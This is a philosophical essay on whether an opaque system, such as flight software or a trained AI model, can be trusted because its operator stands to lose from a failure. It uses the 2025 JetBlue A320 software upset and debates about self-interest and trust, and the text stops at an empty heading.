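# Can we trust an opaque system because its operator has much to lose?

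## What does it mean to trust a system we cannot inspect?

People depend on many *opaque* systems, such as a surgeon's judgement, the software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces and, more recently, trained AI models. A system is opaque if the people who depend on it cannot follow how it reaches its decisions, and sometimes nobody can. One way to gain confidence in such a system is to examine it. Another is to reason that its *operator* will take care to prevent a failure if it has a lot to lose from one. The operator is the person or organisation that chooses the system, runs it and can withdraw it.

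An airline passenger may know nothing about flight software and be unable to read its code, but she knows that the pilot is on board with her and that a crash would ruin the airline. She concludes that the people in charge must have made sure the software works, so she takes her seat.

What the pilot and the airline would themselves lose in a crash is their *stake*. The passenger's confidence is *incentive-based trust*, since it rests on that stake and not on any knowledge of how the system works. The alternative is *direct verification*: gathering evidence about the system itself, by testing it, by proving things about its code or by studying its internal workings. For AI models, the study of internal workings goes by the name of *interpretability*, research that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal computations. (Testing and interpretability both have limits, and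 how severe those limits are is a question of its own.)

There is some evidence that real passengers care about having a pilot on board. In a survey by the bank UBS, reported by Nusca (2017), 54% of passengers said they would refuse to board a remote-controlled plane. A trained human still flies such a plane but wouldn't die if it crashed, so the result is consistent with the idea that passengers want the pilot to share their risk. But passengers may also worry about the radio link, and some respondents may have pictured a plane with no pilot at all, since Nusca uses "pilotless", "fully automated" and "remote-controlled" interchangeably.

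### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

The passenger might be unable to follow the software for any of three reasons, which Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes for machine learning. The company may keep the workings secret. The workings may be open to view, but the passenger may lack the training to read them. Or the process may be too complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built it or run it.

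In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it. He calls the process *essentially* opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Opacity is therefore relative to an agent and a time. Secrecy makes flight software opaque to a passenger today, but not to the manufacturer's engineers. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, and the passenger could overcome her lack of expertise by studying engineering for some years or hiring an engineer, so neither obstacle makes the software essentially opaque to her.

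Complexity can make a system impossible to inspect. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, in which a machine performs so many calculations so fast that no person or group could reproduce or understand the whole process. He dates the change to the 1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods (calculation by repeated random sampling) on electronic computers. Large scientific teams had long divided up their work so that no single member understood all of it, but each piece could still have someone who understood it. Humphreys thinks simulation is opaque for a very different reason, which is that no human can follow some parts of the process between theory and result.

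In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) finds this definition unclear because it doesn't specify which elements X has to know. If an element is a big step, such as solving the model's equations for one date, then there are few elements, a scientist can know the outcome of each, and the simulation is hardly opaque. If an element is a single addition, nobody can know them all, but it's doubtful that anybody needs to, since people use scientific instruments perfectly well without knowing every detail of what goes on inside. Beisbart also discusses a revised definition from Durán and Formanek, who suggest that a process is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. The proof of the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, is opaque in this sense because a computer had to check more than 1,000 configurations.

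Beisbart thinks this is still too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand *why* its outcomes arise. For example, someone could confirm that every sum in a climate simulation is right and still have no idea why it gives a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres rather than half that.

Beisbart's version seems better for questions of trust, for two reasons. It allows for degrees, and most real systems are partly understood. It also picks out the knowledge that people who depend on a system would most want someone to have, because anyone who knows why a system gave the right answer yesterday can judge whether it will do so tomorrow under different conditions. Deep neural networks, the layered networks of simple computing units behind most current AI, do badly by this standard. Their developers can read every number stored in the network.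 But Duenser and Douglas (2023) point out in *Who to Trust, How and Why* that these systems derive their way of deciding from patterns in training data rather than from rules their developers write explicitly, which makes unanticipated behaviour more likely than in other software.

Complexity is the source of opacity that causes the most trouble for incentive-based trust. When a system is opaque because of secrecy or the passenger's lack of training, someone else understands it, usually the operator or a firm the operator can call. The operator's stake then gives people who know what to be careful about a reason to be careful, and the passenger can rely on their knowledge. When the system is too complex for the operator to understand either, he may be desperate to avoid a failure and still not see it coming. He can test the system, use it cautiously and switch it off, so his stake is still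 some evidence that the system is reliable, but we need a further argument to conclude that he has a reliable system because he wants one.

### An opaque operator and an opaque machine

A common reply is that people trust opaque things all the time, especially other people. No patient knows how a surgeon's brain arrives at the decision to stop an operation halfway, and the surgeon doesn't fully know either. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies Humphreys's notion to this kind of case, since many of our own brain processes are inaccessible to us even though we can track what goes in and what comes out. If a surgeon's stake in her patients' survival is good enough for the patient, the argument goes, an airline's stake in its software should be good enough for the passenger.

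An operator's fear of loss can directly improve an opaque process only when that process is the operator's own judgement. A surgeon who fears for her licence and reputation may look twice, ask a colleague or turn down an operation that is beyond her, and this can improve her judgement even if nobody understands how it works. When the process runs in a machine, the operator's fear does not change it, just as an airline's worry about bankruptcy does not change how its software runs. The fear can affect only which machine the operator picks, how well he looks after it, and whether he takes it out of service when something looks wrong. How well he does any of this depends on what he can find out.

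Remote piloting offers a rough test of the claim that having something to lose affects an operator's judgement, because remote pilots still use a pilot's skills but don't risk their lives. Joslin, an aeronautics professor, reports in *Remote pilots and ‘shared fates’* that accident records for uncrewed aircraft show remote pilots with a detached attitude and a habit of needlessly risky manoeuvres. In one US military transcript, a crew member remarks, "Okay, I think it just fell out of the sky." Joslin also reports studies in which remote pilots flew less aggressively after researchers added motion cues to the ground control station, which let them feel some of what the aircraft was doing.

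This is suggestive, but it isn't strong evidence about stakes. The transcripts are anecdotes, and a crew may reasonably take more risks with an aircraft that has nobody in it. The motion studies changed what the pilots felt, but not what they stood to lose. Motion cues also carry information about the aircraft, and Joslin expects richer cues to improve a remote pilot's awareness of the situation, so the pilots may have flown more gently because they knew more. He also names one exception to the appeal of having a pilot on board, the Germanwings suicide crash. Sharing his passengers' fate did not make that pilot protect them, because he did not want to live.

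The passenger's own example includes a case of an opaque machine. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down with no command from its crew. The upset injured 22 people, according to US investigators cited in FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. The suspected source was the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which converts the pilot's stick movements into commands to the control surfaces. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The company's alert to airlines, which appears in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, traced the vulnerability to one ELAC model running software version L104. For most aircraft, the remedy was to return to the previous version. An update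 had apparently made the aircraft easier for radiation to disturb. The SCSC Newsletter (2026) concedes that this may seem surprising, since radiation strikes hardware.

The pilots of that aircraft had their lives at stake, and JetBlue and Airbus also had a great deal to lose, but these stakes did not reveal the weakness in L104. The investigation revealed it after people had been hurt. An ordinary gap in knowledge was enough to produce this result, without essential opacity. The weakness was unknown in October and known by the end of November, and Humphreys allows for such a change by defining opacity relative to a time.

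Operators acted fast when they could act on what they knew. Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320 after plane has sudden altitude* reported that American Airlines had about 480 aircraft of the A320 family, identified some 340 as needing the fix, and expected to finish the vast majority within two days. Of about 6,000 aircraft worldwide that might have needed changes, fewer than 100 were still waiting by the time of FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Having much to lose is supposed to make operators careful and willing to withdraw a system from use, but it doesn't explain all of this response, because European and US regulators had issued emergency directives that left the airlines no choice.

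### Relying on a product and trusting its maker

So far "trust" has stood for any sort of confidence. Philosophers usually define it more narrowly and contrast it with *reliance*, which is acting on the expectation that someone or something will perform, whatever the reason. Most philosophers accept that people rely on chairs but deny that they trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out several accounts of what trust requires beyond reliance. For Annette Baier, trusting someone means counting on her goodwill towards you, and not on her fear or her habits. For Katherine Hawley, trust requires a commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you rely on her, but she doesn't betray you by bringing less one day, because she promised you nothing. Paul Faulkner allows a thinner "predictive" trust, which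 is reliance plus the belief that the other party will do what is expected.

These accounts disagree about whether counting on someone's self-interest is trust, and Baier's clearly implies that it isn't. There is much less disagreement about machines. Karen Jones holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only things that have wills, and she interprets "having a will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies.

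So the passenger relies on the ELAC, and if she trusts anything, she trusts an organisation. Hawley distinguishes the two by asking which reaction would be fitting after a failure. Nobody should feel betrayed by a shelf that gives way under a vase, or by a flight computer that fails. Feeling betrayed by Airbus could make sense, since the company describes safety as its "number one and overriding priority" and so has made something like a commitment. Duenser and Douglas call this combination of relying on the technology and trusting its supplier a "duality of trust". They cite a definition of trust in organisations that suits the passenger well. It is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, *irrespective* of whether one can monitor or control it.

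Trust in a product and trust in its maker can differ, and Duenser and Douglas note that people often use a technology while distrusting the company behind it. It is harder to notice when a good opinion of the maker turns into confidence in the product. Someone who trusts an AI model because she trusts the company that trained it is assuming that the company can make the model do what the company wants. Trusting a person normally involves judging their ability as well as their benevolence and integrity, and a maker with excellent motives can still ship L104.

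It may also be unclear which organisation she is trusting. The French firm Thales built the ELAC. After the JetBlue incident, Thales maintained that its computer fully met Airbus's specification and that the software at fault was not its responsibility, according to reporter.gr's Greek report *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. The airline had bought the aircraft from Airbus and had no part in writing L104. Each company had a different stake in the flight, tied to a different part of the machine. The passenger's thought that "the airline would be ruined" covers only the airline's stake, and the airline probably knew the least about the code.

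Direct verification also requires her to trust organisations. She will never test an ELAC herself, so at best she learns that a regulator or an independent laboratory has done so, and she has to trust that body. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is necessary for trust, but that current methods for opening up deep learning systems do little to make them clearer to most observers. He therefore recommends working on the trustworthiness of the whole arrangement of people and institutions around an AI system. The passenger already depends on such an arrangement, whichever route she takes. She has to trust either that the organisation would suffer if the aircraft crashed, or that it has looked at the software and will report honestly what it found.

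## Can self-interest be a good reason to trust a person?

The airline passenger has to trust somebody, and her most obvious reason to trust the people in charge is that they would hurt themselves by letting her down. Philosophers have mostly debated this kind of reason in cases where one person depends directly on another, with no machine in between. Those simpler cases matter here because if self-interest is a bad reason to trust a shopkeeper or a colleague, it can hardly be a good reason to trust an airline with its software.

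### Hardin's encapsulated interest

The best-known defence of self-interest as a ground for trust is in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) by the political theorist Russell Hardin. *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science* (Frost-Arnold, 2008) explains his view before criticising it. Suppose Mary has a business partner who profits from working with her. If he cheats her, she may find out and leave, so he has a selfish reason to look after her interests. Mary's trust in him is rational if she knows this. Hardin says the partner "encapsulates" Mary's interests in his own, and calls this account of trust *encapsulated interest*.

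Frost-Arnold adds a condition missing from Hardin's first statement of the view. Mary also needs reason to think that her partner knows her interests, because someone can be eager to please her but wrong about what would please her.

Hardin's account requires that the trusted person value the relationship and want it to last, not just that the two people's interests happen to coincide. It also excludes coercion. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume on distrust that Hardin edited, reports his view that a man holding a gun to your head doesn't trust you, although he knows you have an overwhelming interest in obeying him.

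By this standard, the passenger has two different reasons for confidence. The airline wants her to fly again, which is something like encapsulated interest. The pilot may never see her again and needn't care about her, but a crash would kill them both. Hardin would say that the pilot's stake gives her a reason to expect him to fly carefully, but that this expectation isn't trust. Incentive-based trust includes both reasons, and the pilot's stake may still be the better one, since he risks his life and the airline risks losing only one customer.

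### Baier's objection

Baier ties trust to goodwill, so she would deny that even the airline case is trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she gives the example of a shop where somebody has poisoned the food on the shelves. The customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him take precautions, but they *trust* him only if they also count on him not to want them harmed.

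Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by how people can be let down. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them.

Frost-Arnold uses this to argue against Hardin. Suppose I expect you to do something because it is in your interest, and you don't do it. Then I have misjudged your circumstances and should think that I ought to have known better, but you haven't betrayed me. If trust always leaves room for betrayal, then Hardin has described something other than trust.

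She illustrates this with three scientists. Alice needs data from Betty, who she knows is willing to hand over sloppy work if she can get away with it. Alice's friend Claire works in Betty's lab and promises to check the data. Betty knows about the checking, so Alice expects her to be careful. But Claire gets overwhelmed with work and only glances at the data, and Betty notices and hands over some bad work. Claire tells Alice that everything is fine, and Alice's project stalls. Frost-Arnold thinks that Alice can justifiably feel betrayed by Claire but not by Betty, from whom she never expected anything better. Yet Hardin's approach would count Alice's confidence in Betty as rational trust.

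Frost-Arnold concludes that there are two ways of counting on people, and that Hardin explains only one of them. She doesn't go on to say that he is misusing the word "trust", since people say they trust their cars.

Baier's successors distinguish trust from reliance in other ways. Jones's test of having a will covers an airline, but it is less clear that Hawley's test of commitment does. According to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), Hawley doubted that the distinction applies to groups at all. Bennett thinks it can, if trust is reliance based on a favourable view of the other party's commitments. If Hawley was right, nobody can object that the passenger merely relies on the airline, because there is no richer kind of trust for her to have.

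### Whether the objection matters for safety

A passenger who only wants to know how likely a crash is may not care whether she could fairly feel betrayed after one. Goodwill also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The bad data reached Alice through the failings of both Claire, who was a friend, and Betty, who was not. Baier herself describes a babysitter who, with the best of intentions, decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it.

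But motives do matter for prediction, because they affect when a person will stop being reliable. Betty is careful only while she thinks Claire is checking. A colleague with a sense of duty would probably be careful even when nobody was checking, which matters a lot to someone who can't see which pieces of work get checked. Baier's example has a similar limit. She says the customers can trust the shopkeeper not to want them harmed, at least as long as this doesn't get in the way of his profits.

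Baier's objection is a useful warning about self-interest, even for people who don't care whether the word "trust" applies. Self-interest is a good reason to expect someone to perform when he would lose something by performing poorly and knows it. Anyone who relies on it has to know roughly when those conditions hold. Good character has limits too, though different ones (Claire was too busy).

### Advice from people with something to gain

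The passenger doesn't watch the airline's engineers at work, so most of what she knows about how careful they are comes from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. Self-interest can be a reason to doubt what these sources tell her.

Philosophers who write about taking someone's word for something have mostly discussed the speaker's authority. McBrayer (2024) argues in *Caveat Auditor* that conflicts of interest matter far more. His main example, as Brecka (2024) explains it in *Epistemic Autonomy, Trust, and Conflicts of Interest*, is a used-car salesman. The buyer wants to know the truth about the car, and the salesman wants to sell it for as much as possible, so he may gain from her mistakes. McBrayer advises trusting a speaker more when their incentives fit your goal of learning the truth, less when they conflict with it, and a middling amount when they do neither. When there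 is a conflict, he thinks expertise makes matters worse, because an expert is better equipped to deceive you.

McBrayer is right that people pay too little attention to incentives, but it doesn't follow that incentives matter *more* than knowledge. Suppose half the cars on the lot have bad brakes. If a salesman can always tell which ones but praises the brakes of every car, the chance that a car's brakes are good stays at 50% after he praises them. A passer-by with nothing to gain, who judges brakes correctly 60% of the time, raises it to 60% by saying they are good. But an honest passer-by who knows nothing about brakes and guesses also leaves it at 50%. Advice is therefore worthless if either honesty or expertise is missing, and a dishonest expert's advice is also dangerous if he knows which faults this buyer will miss.

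His principle complicates incentive-based trust. An airline that a crash would ruin has a strong reason to maintain its aircraft, but also a strong reason to keep quiet about any fault it finds. Its stake is therefore a reason to trust its maintenance but to be more doubtful of its statements about safety. After the JetBlue incident, Thales maintained that its flight computer met the specification. That may well be true, but Thales would have had reason to say it either way. Airbus's announcement that its own aircraft had a vulnerability deserves more weight, because the company had little reason to make it up.

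Brecka accepts McBrayer's main point and asks when a conflict of interest *requires* a hearer to lower her trust. Everybody has interests, so merely having one can't be enough. McBrayer holds that a hearer who believes there is a conflict has a "defeater", a reason that counts against what she would otherwise believe. Brecka replies that other reasons can defeat a defeater. If the hearer formed her belief about the conflict carelessly, for example, it may not justify any loss of trust.

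He tentatively proposes that a hearer must lower her trust because of a conflict of interest if and only if she is in a position to know that the conflict exists. He tests this on a man at a used-car lot who praises a car's brakes:

- The man dresses and talks like a salesman but isn't one. The buyer isn't required to lower her trust on this ground, since nobody can be in a position to know something false, but she has an excuse if she does.
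- The man isn't a salesman, and nothing suggests that he is. The buyer just assumes it by reflex. She isn't required to lower her trust, and she has no excuse for doing so.
- The man is a salesman, and it is obvious. The buyer ignores the evidence because she likes to think well of people. She is required to lower her trust and has no excuse for failing to.
- The man is a salesman, but there is no sign of it. Brecka says that the buyer is required to lower her trust but has an excuse for not doing so. He allows that we might instead say she isn't in a position to know, in which case the requirement disappears.

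This works better for judging the buyer afterwards than as a rule she could follow at the time. A buyer facing a convincing false salesman has the same evidence as one facing a real salesman, so she can't tell which verdict applies to her. But Brecka's condition rules out lazy cynicism. "They would say that, wouldn't they?" is a good reply to an airline only if the speaker can find out that the airline gains by misleading her on this point.

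Brecka also notes that interests can influence people without their noticing. A politician may sincerely say false and flattering things about a company that funds her campaign. In the same way, an operator with much at stake in a system might convince himself that it is safe, and his sincerity would then be very weak evidence that it is.

### How people weigh an adviser's incentives

Ordinary people seem to follow something close to McBrayer's advice. Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, compared people's judgements with a mathematical model of an ideal listener. The model assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend by a mixture of two rewards:

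speaker's joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's own reward)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker tends to recommend whatever does best by this mixture. The listener knows roughly what the speaker stands to gain and how benevolent he is, and she uses this to infer from his recommendation how good the option probably is for her. If the speaker gets a large bonus, the bonus alone can explain the recommendation, so the listener has less reason to think the option is good. The bonus matters less when λ is high, since a benevolent speaker wouldn't recommend something bad to get it.

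In the first experiment, 626 American adults read about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card version, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommended the card and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Each participant rated all 16 combinations, saying how far they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. Larger bonuses made people more sceptical and closer relationships made them less so. The two effects also interacted, as the model predicts. Average ratings for the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the scenario.

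A much cruder rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from his benevolence, did at least as well overall as the model. Both explained about 32% of the variation in individual ratings. The model was better only at predicting how the effect of a bonus shrinks as the adviser becomes more benevolent. So we can't tell from the first experiment whether people reason about incentives or simply have less trust in anyone who is being paid.

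The second experiment, with 555 participants, distinguished between these possibilities by making the adviser's gain good news for the listener. For instance, the adviser now split the referral bonus with the person who signed up, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Larger incentives raised trust, whereas the crude rule predicts that they lower it. The model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the crude rule's predictions correlated negatively.

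This is good evidence that people can treat an incentive as a reason for trust when they understand that it works in their favour. It doesn't show that they notice this unaided, because the researchers explained the shared rewards to participants beforehand and excluded 83 people who didn't understand them. No single rule of the kind Oktar and colleagues tested fits both experiments, but they acknowledge that people may switch between simple rules to suit the situation.

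The second experiment resembles the case of the pilot on board, whose survival is good news for the passengers. But passengers also have to worry about whether the pilot is competent, and the experiment leaves out that kind of doubt. The speaker in the model already knows how good each option is for the listener, and the person recommending the credit card says he has done a lot of research, so the only question is whether he will share what he knows. If he didn't know how good the options were, no bonus would make his advice worth having.

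### Why scientists believe each other

Philosophers have argued longest about self-interest and trust in the case of scientists, who constantly use results they can't check. An epidemiologist may need a statistician's analysis but be unable to follow it. In papers from 1985 and 1991, John Hardwig argued that scientific knowledge therefore depends on colleagues' character, because anyone who can't check a result has to rely on the honesty and care of whoever produced it. *Science Without Trust* (Machery 2025) cites Hardwig and, more recently, Kristina Rolin for the argument that scientists have to trust each other because they divide up their work.

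Michel Blais's "Epistemic Tit for Tat" (1987) tries to explain the same cooperation without appealing to virtue. Frost-Arnold reports the argument, which uses the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Selfish players will cheat if they play only once, but if they expect to meet again many times, a player who cheats today can lose the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. "Tit for tat" is the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

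Blais takes cheating in science to mean fudging or fabricating results. A cheat might gain some publications, but he must keep working among other scientists, who can ruin his reputation and withdraw his funding. They can also catch him, since "everyone serves as potential watchdog for everyone else". Honesty is in a person's interest when relationships last, punishment hurts and cheating is fairly easy to detect.

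Frost-Arnold thinks that a lot of trust in science doesn't meet these conditions. She imagines two graduate students, Lauri and Monica, who can't leave their advisers without wrecking their careers. Their university supervises its professors badly, and Lauri has seen it punish students who reported fraud. Neither student can penalise her adviser for treating her badly. Lauri trusts hers anyway because she has no other way of getting a doctorate, while Monica trusts hers because she has evidence that he is a morally upright professional. Scientists who collaborate across disciplines lack the expertise to recognise bad work by their partners, so they can't punish it.

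In reply to cases like this, Hardin argues that the weak mostly don't trust the strong. Frost-Arnold answers that they often do, and that we can't call all of this trust irrational, because so many collaborations between disciplines succeed.

Her examples are not all equally strong objections to Blais. Lauri has to gamble on her adviser, and her trust gives us no reason to think that the adviser will behave well. Monica does have such a reason, and Blais's approach leaves it out. The example of the collaborators is a weaker objection, because someone other than the victim can detect the fraud. A biologist can't spot her physicist partner's sloppy work, but other physicists can, and he knows it. Similarly, the passenger couldn't find a fault in the flight software, but a regulator might. The operator's self-interest fails to protect her only if nobody can find the fault, or if those who can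 aren't looking for it.

### Honesty and the pursuit of credit

Scientists look for each other's mistakes mainly by replication, repeating a study with new data or methods. In *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust*, Desmond asks whether more replication would make scientists' claims trustworthy if scientists cared only about credit. He uses "default trust" to mean that a scientist believes what a competent colleague asserts about the colleague's own field, unless it conflicts with something she already believes. She may suspect an honest error, but not a lie. Desmond thinks peer review depends on default trust, because reviewers mostly check for honest errors and can rarely detect fabricated data from a manuscript.

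In his model, a published claim can meet one of four fates. A replication can clearly confirm it, clearly refute it or give an unclear answer, or nobody may try to replicate it. A scientist's expected credit is the credit for each outcome multiplied by its probability:

C = C(confirmed) × P(confirmed) + C(refuted) × P(refuted) + C(unclear) × P(unclear) + C(untested) × P(untested)

Desmond assumes that confirmation earns the most credit, followed by an unclear result, then no test, and that refutation earns the least.

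Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 4, 1 and −10 points. A scientist has an important finding that somebody is certain to try to replicate, and she thinks it has a 60% chance of being true. If she states it clearly enough for a replication to settle it, she can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If she leaves out a crucial detail, so that no replication will be conclusive, she gets 4. She will therefore publish the vague version unless she is more than 70% confident in the finding. Paying other scientists to attempt more replications would not change her choice, because none of them could refute the vague version.

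Desmond concludes that in a world of pure credit-seekers, a scientist could justifiably believe only claims that are both significant and clearly falsifiable. For any other claim, she would have to work out whether her colleague gained by telling the truth. He assumes that scientists trust each other far more widely, often with good reason, so he doubts that credit-seeking can fully explain their behavior.

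The argument works against one kind of incentive, but it doesn't show that every incentive would fail. If journals refused vague claims, or if confirmation were worth 20 points in the example, the clear version would bring a greater reward. Still, the model shows a real weakness in trusting people because of what they could lose. A penalty for getting caught gives people a reason to do good work, but also a reason to avoid any test that could show their work to be bad.

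### Relying on colleagues without trusting them

Machery denies that science needs the kind of trust that Hardwig and Desmond are trying to explain. On his definition, you trust a colleague's report if you are disposed to believe and act on the assumption that she has good reasons for it. You *rely* on her if you assume only that she can produce well-founded reports and is trying to. This is weaker than the usual sense of reliance, which involves expecting the other person to succeed. Her motive for trying doesn't matter to Machery, so it can be self-interest.

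He compares scientists to baseball players. Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters ever, got a hit in about 37% of his at-bats. Managers shouldn't assume that a batter will get a hit, but they have to put somebody in the line-up, and they can have good reasons for picking one player over another. Similarly, a scientist can use a colleague's result while suspending judgement about whether it is right. She is justified if she chose the colleague for real signs of competence and good intentions.

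Machery also describes a senior scientist who found that a postdoctoral researcher had been making up exciting data. She had stopped reviewing his original data because she wanted to believe the results, and afterwards she felt that he had betrayed a "sacred trust". Machery advises her to continue doing research but to rely on collaborators for whom she has good evidence, instead of trusting as she did before.

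This is sensible advice for scientists, because they can usually check again later. Machery's example of reliance outside baseball is a hiker who gets directions from someone who isn't sure of them, then asks again when he meets another person. The passenger can't check again halfway through a flight. It is encouraging if the people responsible for the software can write good code and are trying to, but she needs them to have succeeded. When a system's failures kill people, reliance in Machery's sense justifies testing the system but not boarding the plane.

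### What self-interest can't supply

None of these philosophers thinks that motives are enough. Frost-Arnold follows Hardin in setting competence aside, because her subject is why people act as they do, but she grants that it usually makes no sense to trust someone to do what he clearly can't. Desmond's default trust extends only to scientists competent in the field, and Machery's colleagues have to be able to do the work as well as willing to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes competence and willingness as clear conditions for being trustworthy, and reports a controversy about whether the willingness has to come from a particular motive.

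Hardin and Blais have a good case in that controversy as far as safety is concerned. If bad work is likely to come to light and would do the person responsible serious harm, self-interest can stand in for good character. It gives them a reason to try, but they also have to be able to do the work, and self-interest can make them able only when the knowledge they lack is available. A statistician who fears for their reputation can take a course or call in a specialist, but if nobody knows how to solve the problem, that fear won't improve their answer.

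## When does an operator's stake show that a machine is reliable?

Probably the best argument for relying on an operator's stake is that we trust statisticians and surgeons without understanding their minds. On this view, an airline passenger can trust an opaque machine on the same terms, because its operator would suffer if it failed.

### The argument from human opacity

The best-known case for treating people and machines alike comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They suspect that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer can give a reason for turning somebody down, but that reason may have little to do with how she decided. They quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with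 a human credit checker than an unshaven one, though an officer would probably not record appearance as a reason. They also cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, even though most of them try their best to stay impartial.

People often don't notice that their own explanations are wrong. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to justify their choice. Most participants missed the swap and sincerely explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

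In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords said nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could produce a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers can't meet this standard, and that enforcing it could keep accurate systems out of the fields that would gain most from them. They would hold machines to roughly the standard we apply to people, whom we expect to give a few reasons that mattered to the decision rather than an account of every step.

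In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) applies the same idea to trust. He imagines an opaque military AI system that has worked as intended under a huge range of test conditions and holds back when a target is unclear. He thinks people could reasonably judge it capable, reliable and even (with some awkwardness) ethical. Humans are opaque to each other too, and in his view "trust does not demand transparency, and arguably never has". He suggests that people who work with such systems should see themselves as handlers of something like a trained dog. A handler may not know why a dog behaves as it does, but after long experience he can sense when it is likely to misbehave.

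Galois' *Should It Be Easier to Trust Machines or Harder to Trust Humans?*, a blog post based on a 2021 talk, points out that driving examiners give licences to people who drive well in a test, without asking them to explain every decision.

These examples show that people can reasonably rely on something without understanding how it works. But they all involve direct verification of the system. Drivers and Wood's military system are tested, and the handler gets his feel for his dog by watching how it behaves. The argument from human opacity is therefore a good reply to anyone who says we must look inside a machine before relying on it, but it doesn't show that an operator's fear of loss can replace a test.

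The dog example also shows that familiarity can make people more confident than they should be. Wood says that owners may trust their pets much more than an animal psychologist would, and he admits in a footnote that they aren't always as good at predicting what their pets will do.

### Why it is easier to trust people

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the case made by Zerilli and colleagues as an argument with two premises, which he goes on to oppose:

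1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Even if the first premise is true, the second is doubtful. How much we need to know about how something works depends on what else we know about it. Two things can be equally opaque, yet we may know far more about how one of them behaves, and we know a lot about how people behave.

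A driving examiner needs to watch a learner only briefly, mostly in ordinary traffic, because she already knows a great deal about human drivers. She knows, for example, that a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. Galois makes this point about teaching. An instructor can tell a careless learner that a situation is dangerous because a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, and count on him to share her idea of a pedestrian, regardless of clothing or weather.

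We can't assume that a neural network that does well on ordinary cases will do well on unusual ones. In one experiment, researchers made a three-dimensional model of a turtle and painted it so that Google's image classifier almost always labelled it a rifle, from nearly any angle and in nearly any light. The classifier could have labelled any number of ordinary turtles correctly beforehand. So if a person and a machine pass the same driving test with the same marks, the result is better evidence of the person's reliability than of the machine's.

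Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the special worry about opaque algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how humans make decisions. That belief may explain why many people are less troubled by the opacity of a judge or a doctor. But other people on the road care whether a driver will stop for a pedestrian, and they can predict that he will without understanding his brain.

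*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that trust between people has never depended on seeing into each other's minds. Groups respond to broken norms with anger, gossip and exclusion, and the person who broke them often feels guilty. The essay cites experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which people spent their own money to punish those who exploited the group. Cooperation held when punishment was possible and collapsed otherwise. An AI system has nothing comparable to lose, so it has no internal check when its behaviour goes wrong.

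The author calls this a hypothesis and raises an obvious difficulty with it, which is that we trust bridges and calculators even though they feel no guilt either. The absence of fear in a machine means we lack one of the reasons for confidence that we have with people, but it isn't a reason for distrust. We need something else in its place, such as the engineering knowledge we have for bridges.

Johansson's experiments support this contrast between people and machines. In follow-up studies, the participants he had tricked chose between the same faces again and kept picking the one they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. Giving a reason seems to commit a person to acting on it later, partly because others will criticise her if she doesn't. Her reasons can therefore be a better guide to her next decision than to her last one. When developers use a separate program to explain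 an opaque model, the explanations don't affect what the model does later.

Sanctions on an operator can sometimes change what happens inside its machine, though only indirectly. An operator that fears another failure can have its model retrained, much as a manager might reprimand an employee. But developers can only retrain a model against problems they can detect or anticipate. A nurse who is afraid of harming a patient will look out for dangers nobody has warned her about, whereas a machine's operator has to look for such dangers itself.

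This does not mean that every machine needs more transparency than every person. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard of transparency, but only for two kinds of situations. We may have little need for a double standard when we know a machine's behaviour well from long use.

### Five premises

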